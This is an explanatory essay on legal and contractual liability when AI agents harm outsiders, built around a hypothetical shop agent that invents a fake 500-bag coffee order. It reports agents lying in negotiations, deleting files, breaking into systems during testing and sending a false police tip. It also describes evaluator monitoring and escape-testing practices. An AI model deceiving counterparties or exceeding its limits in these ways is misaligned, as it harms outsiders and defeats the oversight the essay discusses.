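Anthropic requires "consumer-facing chatbots or AI agents that communicate directly with external users" to disclose that they are AI. A coffee wholesaler isn't a consumer, and it is unclear whether it is a user. Anthropic defines users as people who submit inputs to its products, including through other companies' software. The scaffold passes the wholesaler's reply to the model as an input, but the wholesaler doesn't know this. The research group would more clearly break the rules if its agent signed the emails with an invented human name, because Anthropic bans fake personas that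 convince people they are dealing with a human.

Anthropic gives job applicants more protection because it treats screening and hiring as high-risk. A qualified person must review the AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must know that AI was involved. Andon Labs would be in breach if Luna, Andon Market's Claude agent, still told applicants it was an AI only when they asked, and nobody else told them.

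None of the labs' lists of areas that need human review includes negotiating coffee prices. OpenAI comes closest to requiring review in such a case, because users of its agents must provide oversight suited to the task, including "reviewing actions and communications". Google forbids customers to automatically bypass an agent's requests for human confirmation, but this rule applies only if the agent makes such a request. Anthropic lets the customer decide "where human review is appropriate", and in the shop case the customer was the research group, which had already decided against it.

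### Rules for the model and duties for the lab

Labs also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and why, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI first published its counterpart, the Model Spec, in 2024. Both cover businesses that build on the model, which Anthropic calls operators and OpenAI calls developers. An operator can give the model a role, a task and a list of forbidden topics, and the model should normally obey, much as an employee follows a manager's reasonable instructions. But the lab's own rules come first. In the Model Spec's "chain of command", OpenAI's rules rank highest, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's.

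Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, operators accept responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they agree to the usage policy. Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude. Claude should almost never lie, and when it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the other side less explicit protection because its honesty rules focus more on the people the model is working for.

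If a Claude agent produced a false quote, the research group would therefore have broken Anthropic's usage policy, because its agent misled someone. The model would also have departed from the constitution, which Anthropic wrote and trained it to follow. If Anthropic relied only on the usage policy, it would hold a customer responsible for a lie that its own training was supposed to prevent.

A model can't owe a contractual duty, so in practice Anthropic has to meet the constitution's demands on Claude by training for honesty, testing the result and reporting failures. But the constitution isn't a promise to customers. In its commercial terms, Anthropic provides the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate.

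The labs also don't promise to catch every breach of their policies. Anthropic has a team that monitors use, and it describes what the team may do about violations without requiring it to act. OpenAI is more explicit about the outside apps that customers connect to ChatGPT, saying it may review or remove them but "will have no obligation to" do so.

The moral case for a duty is stronger. A lab that bans deception by agents has evidently foreseen it. The lab can also reduce the model's tendency to lie, and it may learn through monitoring that a particular customer's agent is misleading people. If it learns this and does nothing, it has the knowledge and the control that blame requires.

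Labs should be judged by what they could reasonably have found out, so that choosing not to monitor is no excuse. Otherwise, a lab might prefer not to monitor, to avoid the duty that monitoring creates.

How much a lab can find out about its customers' use of a model depends partly on how it sells the model. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and its *Service Specific Terms* say that Anthropic normally can't see what those customers send or receive. For designated models, though, customers on every platform must let Anthropic keep and review this material for safety. If the shop used one of these models, Anthropic would have much less reason to say it couldn't have known.

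### Why a contract binds only its parties

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Two neighbours might agree that neither will ever owe more than $100 for damage by a dog. A passer-by bitten by one of their dogs could still claim $3,000, because she never agreed to that limit and the neighbours had no power to give away her rights.

The wholesaler isn't a party to the contract between the lab and the research group, so the contract's limit on what the lab owes the group doesn't apply to the wholesaler. The research group promised the lab that its agent wouldn't mislead anyone, but only the lab can enforce that promise, unless the two of them meant to give outsiders a right to enforce it. A usage policy's ban on deception therefore usually protects the wholesaler only if the lab decides to act.

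Contracts separate companies along the supply chain in the same way. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets business customers build its service into their own products. Its contract rules out any "direct contractual relationship" between xAI and those customers' users, and makes each customer responsible to xAI for its users. If something goes wrong, complaints and money pass through each company in turn, and can be blocked by any company that is bankrupt or protected by its contract.

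### Following a $5,000 loss

Suppose the shop's agent also tells the wholesaler that an office tower has ordered 500 bags of coffee with the tower's logo. The wholesaler roasts the coffee and labels the bags, then discovers that the order doesn't exist. It can't sell the bags and loses $5,000.

An organization harmed by the agent can ask the research group, the software firm and the lab to pay, but whether it can force any of them to depends on liability law. The contracts matter afterwards, when whoever has paid tries to pass on the cost. The most important clauses are indemnities, in which one party promises to cover another's losses or legal claims, and liability caps, which limit how much one party can owe the other.

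Anthropic's terms limit what either side can owe the other to the "Fees paid by Customer" over the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If the lab used these terms and the research group had paid $1,800 for the model in the past year, the cap would be $1,800.

| Who pays the wholesaler first | What the contract does | Lab ends up paying | Research group ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|
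| Research group | The lab broke no promise | $0 | $5,000 |
| Research group | The lab broke a promise, and the cap applies | At most $1,800 | At least $3,200 |
| Lab | The research group's indemnity applies | $0 | $5,000 |
| Lab | The indemnity doesn't apply | $5,000 | $0 |

The research group would struggle to qualify even for the second row. It would have to show that the lab broke a promise, and the lab never promised that the model would be truthful. The contract also excludes indirect losses, and the lab could argue that a payment to an outsider is an indirect loss. If the group was using a trial version of a service, Anthropic would owe at most $1,000.

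The lab is better protected in the third row. A customer must cover claims related to any use that violates the usage policy, and the agent's lie probably violated it. The customer must also cover claims related to its inputs, which include the profit target in the system prompt. The research group can avoid this indemnity only to the extent that the claim arises from the lab's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. If the lab had lied about test results that showed constant bluffing, the group could argue fraud. Ordinary carelessness in training isn't a listed exception, though the group might argue that negligence is a violation of law.

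Anthropic also indemnifies its customers, but only against intellectual property claims, such as a complaint that Claude copied someone's text. This would not help a customer whose agent had lied. If the $1,800 cap had also applied to the customer's indemnity, the lab in the third row would have recovered only $1,800 and borne the other $3,200 itself.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement went further in the lab's favour. Customers had to cover claims related to their applications or content, whether or not they had broken a rule, and the clause made no exception for OpenAI's own fault. A version dated January 1, 2026 has replaced it. Customers can still recover no more than they paid in the previous 12 months, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

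An indemnity is worth only as much as the party that gave it can pay. If the research group is three students with $600 between them, the lab can recover at most $600 of the $5,000 loss. If the wholesaler has a good claim only against the students, it can't collect from the lab, however much money the lab has.

### Software that anyone can download

OpenClaw, the scaffold in the matplotlib case, is free under the MIT licence, a short licence that many open-source projects use. It provides the software without any warranty and rules out claims against the software's authors. This stops the research group from recovering the $5,000 from the volunteers, but it doesn't bind the wholesaler, who never downloaded the software. The licence also contains no indemnity, so if the wholesaler won a claim against the volunteers, it wouldn't entitle them to recover the money from the research group. The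 volunteers therefore have less contractual protection than Anthropic.

The Apache licence, another common choice, lets a firm sell a warranty on volunteers' code, but only on its own behalf, and the firm must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. If the shop's software firm had packaged a free scaffold and promised customers that it was safe, it couldn't pass the cost of that promise to the scaffold's developers.

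Some models are free to download. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which ran one of Andon Labs' vending machines, under the Apache licence. Once somebody runs such a model on their own computer, the developer can't watch what it does or switch it off. The developer is still responsible for how it trained the model and for releasing it, but whoever runs the model now has the day-to-day control that a usage policy depends on.

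### Sensible assignment or shifted risk

Labs have a good argument for terms like these. The research group chose the goal, knew that the wholesaler was real and could have read the emails. A lab with many customers knows none of this about most of them. Making the lab pay would also raise prices for everyone. If one customer in ten caused a $5,000 loss each year, the lab would have to charge every customer, including the careful ones, another $500 a year to cover the losses.

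But the argument applies only to what the customer controls. The research group couldn't retrain the model, and it may not have known how often the model bluffed. Anthropic warns customers that factual statements in outputs "may be false, incomplete, misleading", but this is true of every model on the market, so the warning doesn't help a customer choose between a model that bluffs in 2% of negotiations and one that bluffs in 30%.

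The terms are also less balanced than they look. In Anthropic's contract, both sides have the same liability cap and both give an uncapped indemnity, but when an agent deceives an outsider, only the customer's indemnity applies. Anthropic can change the contract with 30 days' notice, and a small research group is unlikely to negotiate a better one. Some customers may get different terms on permitted uses, as Anthropic says it may tailor its use restrictions for certain government customers.

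Some terms are one-sided. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* caps OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and requires the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

Both views are partly right, because the phrase "solely responsible" in the contracts covers both a customer's bad decisions and flaws in the model that only the lab could have fixed. A fairer contract would keep the customer responsible for its goals, permissions and supervision, but make the lab bear losses from any tendency of the model that it knew about and didn't disclose. This would cost a lab very little if it disclosed the tendencies it knew about.

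Usage policies and contracts don't settle who deserves blame. A contract is useful evidence of each party's duties because it shows what they agreed to do, but a lab is still to blame for its own carelessness even if a customer has agreed to pay for it. A third party, such as a wholesaler, had no part in the agreement and is in a weaker position than the lab or the customer, which is partly why statutes can override some of these terms.

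### Partners that test models without safeguards

Evaluators who test models with a lab's filters switched off need different rules, because the ordinary rules are written for models with the filters on. After the break-ins during testing in 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it published on August 31.

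- By default, the test environment has no internet access and connects only to the model. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the evaluator has the model try to escape, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable.
- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".
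- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs. If the model goes beyond its limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The evaluator is responsible for most of this work, including the wording of limits, which Anthropic and Irregular had each left out or left to the other. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic will help determine whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. Anthropic also says it follows the practices itself, which gives outsiders a standard for judging its own tests, even though they can't enforce it.

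The practices cover hacking tests and exempt customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. They therefore do not apply to an experiment like the coffee shop, although it deals with real strangers by design. The research group could still usefully adopt two of them by checking that an honest agent can reach the profit target and telling the agent plainly what it is not allowed to do to get there.

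The published practices do not cover who compensates an outsider if a test goes wrong. Individual contracts may cover this, but most are private. Anthropic shows the extra terms of its special access programmes only to customers who are about to join them. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its usage policies case by case, sometimes under written terms specific to that partner.

Anthropic and its partners haven't published their agreements for Project Vend (with Andon Labs) or the hacking tests (with Irregular). Either agreement might follow the standard terms, under which the partner indemnifies Anthropic, or might have Anthropic indemnify the partner instead. The public accounts show who stocked the shelves, who built the test networks and, in part, who wrote the prompts, but not who had promised to watch the agents or who would have paid if Claudius had cost a real supplier $5,000.

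## Legal liability to an injured outsider

To recover the $5,000 it lost on the invented order, the coffee wholesaler needs a legal claim that doesn't depend on the contracts between the lab, the software firm and the research group. Claims for deliberate deception, or for breaking a deal with the wholesaler, would mainly be against the research group. The wholesaler can in principle sue all three for negligence or product liability, and courts already have rules for dividing a loss among several defendants.

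### Negligence claims against each party

The wholesaler has to prove every element of negligence, from duty to causation, separately for each defendant.

The wholesaler's biggest obstacle is showing that anyone owed it a duty, because it lost only money. American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Otherwise, a careless driver who blocked a bridge might be liable for lost income to every business in town. The main exception covers careless false statements that the speaker expects a particular person to rely on. It fits the research group best, since the group's agent wrote to this wholesaler about this order, and the lab worst, since the lab had never heard of the wholesaler. If the agent had instead made the wholesaler's roasting machine catch fire, all three would find it much harder to deny that they owed a duty.

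Causation is easier to prove than it would be under the but-for test alone. Courts usually make an exception when two factors were each enough to produce the harm, and treat both as causes. The profit goal and the missing check were two such factors in one version of the shop case. A later party's carelessness doesn't normally release an earlier party from liability if the earlier party should have expected it. If customers commonly fail to read the emails, the lab can't escape liability just because the research group didn't read them.

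### When the model is part of a larger product

Product liability covers defects in what a company sells. If a bottle leaves the factory cracked and cuts someone, the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled, because American product liability rules were developed for physical goods. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), an announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office. American product liability also usually excludes purely financial losses, so at present it would help the victim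 of a fire more than it would help the wholesaler.

A component maker is liable if its component is defective. It is usually not liable if another company builds a sound component into a dangerous product, unless it took a substantial part in designing that product. A tyre maker, for instance, is not liable for a car's faulty brakes. A lab whose model bluffs no more than its competitors' models could argue that it supplied a sound component and that the software firm should have added a check. The lab would lose this defence if it had helped to design the shop, as Anthropic did in Project Vend.

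The maker is also usually not liable for a defect that somebody else introduced by substantially modifying the product. Suppose the software firm retrains the model on sales transcripts, and the share of negotiations in which it bluffs rises from 2% to 30%. The firm should be liable for the increase. If the share was already 30% and retraining didn't change it, the lab can't blame the modification. Writing an ordinary system prompt is hardly a modification, because labs sell their models for customers to prompt. Similarly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, a deployer could become liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

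### Dividing the $5,000

Suppose the wholesaler overcomes these obstacles and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the research group for running the agent unsupervised, 30% to the software firm for leaving out a check and 20% to the lab for its model's tendency to bluff. If everyone can pay, they owe $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000 respectively, but the research group consists of three students with $600 between them.

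Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the wholesaler never recovers the $1,900 that the students can't pay. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the wholesaler the full $5,000, though the wholesaler can collect it only once. It could demand the full amount from the lab, which could then seek contribution from the others, meaning repayment of whatever it paid beyond its own share. The lab would recover $1,500 from the software firm and $600 from the students, so it would bear $2,900 itself.

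Some states instead divide an insolvent defendant's unpaid share among the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault. The software firm and the lab are at fault in the ratio 3:2, so the firm covers $1,140 of the unpaid $1,900 and the lab covers $760.

| Rule | Research group pays | Software firm pays | Lab pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $600 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,900 |
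| Joint and several, lab sued first | $600 | $1,500 | $2,900 | $0 |
| Joint and several, unpaid share spread | $600 | $2,640 | $1,760 | $0 |

California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant with more than half of the responsibility, which nobody has in this example.

Joint and several liability makes the lab and the software firm, rather than the wholesaler, bear the students' unpaid share. This can seem unfair to a rich defendant, because a lab with 1% of the fault might have to pay nearly the whole bill. But the wholesaler had no way of checking whether the people behind the agent could pay for its mistakes, while the lab and the software firm accepted the students as customers and could have required them to buy insurance.

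The wholesaler's own carelessness can also reduce its award, under a rule known as comparative fault. If the jury assigns the wholesaler 10% of the fault for not phoning the office tower, the award falls to $4,500. Many states reject the claim altogether once the victim's share reaches about half, and a few reject it if the victim was at fault at all.

Jurors can't assign a share of fault to the agent, so some may assign that share to the victim instead, as happened in the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. If this raised the wholesaler's share from 10% to 25%, its award for a $5,000 loss would fall from $4,500 to $3,750.

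### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. In the shop case, that includes all three parties. None of them may argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was more at fault.

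Under AB 316, the three parties can't defend themselves by blaming the agent, but they can still blame each other. The law also doesn't create a new kind of claim, so the wholesaler still has to prove negligence or something similar.

A lab cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent lied on its own initiative, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen such a lie. A good lawyer can often recast the first argument as the second. The wholesaler's best answer is evidence that the lab, or anyone else, had seen models lie in similar situations.

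AB 316 makes no exception for research or for people who earn nothing from an agent. If California law applied and an AI Village agent harmed someone, Sage, like a large company, could not defend itself by blaming the agent.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer of the larger product chose to build it in. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer.

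When several of these parties are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. None of the parties can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

The directive won't help the wholesaler, though. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It would help a customer whose family photographs the agent deleted while preparing a picture for her coffee bag. The model might be defective because it tends to delete files nobody asked it to touch, or the scaffold because it gave the agent permission to delete them. If both were defective, the customer could recover her whole loss from either company.

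An injured outsider would probably not know which company was at fault, because the companies hold the logs. A court can order them to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible case. It can also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive covers manufacturers and certain other companies in the supply chain, so a research group that only runs another company's agent isn't liable under it. A group that writes its own scaffold counts as a manufacturer, but it has a defence if it neither supplied the scaffold to anyone nor used it in a commercial activity. This defence would be stronger for a volunteer whose agent writes thank-you letters than for a group that sells coffee to the public, even if the group considers its shop an experiment.

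The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects, but the volunteers who wrote the software aren't.

A non-commercial experimenter could still face an ordinary negligence claim under the national law of an EU country. The European Commission proposed common rules for fault-based claims about AI but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

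### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties that regulators can enforce with fines, but it gives an injured outsider no right to compensation. A breach of those duties may still help the outsider's claim, because a court may treat it as evidence that a product was defective or a company was careless.

A provider's duties pass to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then help that company by providing information and technical access, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such uses.

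Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' Stockholm café, advertised for staff, and hiring is a high-risk use. If the high-risk rules applied to a café like this one, Andon Labs would probably be the provider of the hiring system, even though another company trained the model. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The coffee shop's negotiations aren't a high-risk use, so the postponement doesn't affect the wholesaler.

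The Act also has two research exemptions. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

A simulated vending business with invented suppliers would easily qualify, but a shop that writes to real wholesalers might not, particularly if it also tries to make money. The lab keeps its duties either way, because it didn't develop its commercial model solely for the research group's experiment.

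The Act can cover non-commercial projects, since a company can be a provider of a system it gives away. It exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. That exemption would protect a hobbyist, but probably not an organisation like Sage.

For a low-risk agent such as the shop's, the most relevant duty is disclosure. The provider must design the system so that people who deal with it directly know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. In the shop's case, this duty would fall on the software firm, or on the research group if it had written the scaffold itself and couldn't rely on a research exemption.

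### What courts have decided

Courts have so far mostly dealt with companies that communicated with the public through their own AI systems. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes two such cases. In one, a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected the argument that users can check the answers. In an American negligence case, the research group might make the same argument to reduce the wholesaler's award.

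In the other case, an Air Canada chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ruled that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. It found that the airline had carelessly misled the passenger, so the passenger could claim for a purely financial loss.

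Schneier concludes that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. On this view, the research group would be liable for the invented order even though the lab's model wrote it. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have a reason to replace human workers with AI to avoid responsibility for mistakes.

A United Nations model law on automated contracting, which is binding only in countries that adopt it, contains a similar rule. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that the law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. The wholesaler had no reason to suspect this, so if the message about the office tower counted as a purchase by the shop, the research group would have to honour it under this rule.

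The two rulings don't show how to divide a loss, because in one Google had trained and run its own system, and in the other the passenger sued only the airline.

A lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face is unlikely to fill the gap either. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on September 29, 2026, under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As of early December, no court appears to have divided a loss among a model developer, a scaffold builder and an experimenter.

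### Who could prevent the harm and who could pay

Legal scholars have proposed clearer ways to decide which party is liable. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts with the danger that every party will blame the agent's autonomy. The ordinary law on human agents could make this worse, because it tends to hold people less responsible for agents they control less. A research group could therefore reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less.

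Under Kolt's alternative, liability depends on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The relevant facts include who had the safety-test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who has money and technical skill.

| Party | Could it have prevented the $5,000 loss? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | Yes, by reading the emails or simulating the wholesalers | Only $600 |
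| Software firm | Yes, by holding emails for approval | Yes |
| Lab | Partly, by training the model to be more honest | Yes |

The test points most clearly to the software firm, although the hypothetical jury assigned most of the fault to the research group. According to the incentive argument, companies that can prevent harm will do so if they expect to pay for it, and the injured outsider will actually receive the money.

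The main objection is that the party best placed to prevent the harm may not be the one able to pay for it. The students could have prevented the loss most cheaply but have few assets, whereas the lab may have to pay partly because it is rich. Kolt doesn't specify how to weigh the two considerations. Requiring an agent to be insured before it deals with outsiders would reduce the conflict, because the party best placed to prevent the harm would then also be able to pay.

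Kolt finds more useful guidance in another rule about human agents, which makes an employer or other principal liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising them. With an AI agent, the lab trains the model, and the research group selects and supervises it. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

He also warns about holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, though it seems reasonable to expect more from an agent built for buying coffee. A wealthy lab might respond by refusing to build specialised agents, which would leave the work to smaller companies that build less safe ones.

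### Tracing the agent's behaviour back to people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a method for finding human fault behind an agent's act. They imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can say that the request was innocent.

Under Mukherjee and Chang's method, investigators examine three features of the AI. They use its goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care that someone took. They then draw a graph linking these features to the choices of developers, companies that retrained the model, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang stress that they don't want to make the AI a legal person.

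In the shop case, the agent's notes might show that it invented the order to get a bulk discount and expected the wholesaler to start roasting. The graph could link the research group's profit target to the agent's goal, the lab's training to its willingness to invent an order, and the software firm to the missing check. The method gives companies a reason to add safety features and keep good records, because both could help show that they took care.

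But an agent's notes may not show how it reached a decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a model's explanation of its reasoning "has no necessary connection with the truth". Anthropic had to withdraw its early confidence about what Claude believed during the break-ins for a similar reason. Even a reliable record of the agent's goal might not show whether it came from training or from instructions, and the division of fault between the lab and the research group depends on which it was.

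Mukherjee and Chang cite a precedent in Roman law, which held masters liable for the business dealings of the people they enslaved. A master who had ordered a deal was fully liable. If the deal concerned a fund that the enslaved person managed, the master's liability stopped at the value of the fund. A similar limit would work badly for AI agents. The students could give their agent a $50 budget, and it could still cause a $5,000 loss with an email that costs almost nothing to send.

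### Making developers pay even when they were careful

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already makes people pay for harm from such activities because they create large risks even when done carefully.

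Suppose a lab could spend $2 million on honesty training that would prevent 1,000 false orders a year, each costing a wholesaler $5,000, for a total of $5 million a year. Under negligence law, the lab might skip the training if it expected that few wholesalers could prove that skipping it was careless. Under strict liability, the lab would have to pay for those losses itself, so the training would save it money.

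The strongest objection is that the lab would also pay for mistakes it can't prevent. The research group might take less care if it knew the lab would cover its losses. The lab could raise its prices for risky uses or refuse to serve customers who don't check their agents' emails, but it can't do either once it has released a model for anyone to download.

Another objection, made by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, is that liability rules that differ from state to state would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) disputes his argument for blocking state rules. A small developer may struggle to pay a large claim, but the developer's size does not reduce the outsider's loss.

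Even a large company can't pay more in damages than it owns. In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing law doesn't adequately deter very large harms. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he explains his remedy, which is to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". The developer would then owe large damages while it could still pay them.

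ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with two alternatives. The government could offer companies immunity if they accepted outside audits and disclosed information, or a compensation scheme could pay victims regardless of fault. This scheme would suit the wholesaler, for whom recovering $5,000 matters more than a ruling on the model's training. But unless careless parties paid more into the scheme, they would have little financial reason to take more care.

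### The American debate in the autumn of 2026

The Trump administration has favoured lawsuits over new rules for keeping AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) had made the case for liability in August. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for risks before releasing a model.

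The word "creators" does not settle which party is liable, because the lab created the model, the software firm created the scaffold and the research group created the shop. Legal experts also doubt that current law covers agents well. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own.

On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". A company that ignored this demand for answerability might anger the government, but the warning gives an injured outsider no legal basis to sue.

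Congress had meanwhile begun to consider new laws. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley summed up his preferred rule as "if you break it, you pay for it". His support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley is sponsoring with Senator Chris Murphy, is narrower than his slogan suggests. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan, it would amend the federal hacking law and apply different tests to operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had failed to take reasonable precautions. Both could face criminal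 charges and civil claims.

Developers are easier to hold liable, since the test for them covers what they should have known. A small group of experimenters who had no idea that their agent might attack anyone would probably escape liability as operators. If they had also built the agent, a court might ask whether they counted as developers too. The bill would not help the coffee wholesaler, because inventing an order isn't hacking.

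Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further by making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. It is therefore close to the rule Weil supports, while the Hawley–Murphy bill still considers fault. Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes Trahan's draft as an attempt to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm.

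Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a middle position at the September hearing. He said that negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law might already apply to some incidents, but predicted "a lot of confusing case law". Liu reports that Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This would protect people from the most serious harms, but the wholesaler would still have to prove that somebody was careless.

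A federal law could also weaken protections that outsiders already have. Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, it might override AB 316, and companies could again try to blame an autonomous agent in a California court.

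Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". For example, an agent might break into a stranger's computer even though nobody intended it and everyone took reasonable care. The hacking law would not apply without intent, a negligence claim would fail without carelessness, and a product liability claim could fail because a court might decide that the model was not a product.

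The Hawley–Murphy bill would leave most of this gap open, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would still not be liable. Trahan's draft would close the gap for the harms it covers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also thinks the main gaps are in model developers' liability.

Weil's gap is about who pays, so it can exist even when nobody deserves blame and there is no gap in moral responsibility. If everyone was careful, the loss must fall on either the developer, which profits from selling its model, or the stranger whose computer the agent broke into, and current law may leave it with the stranger.
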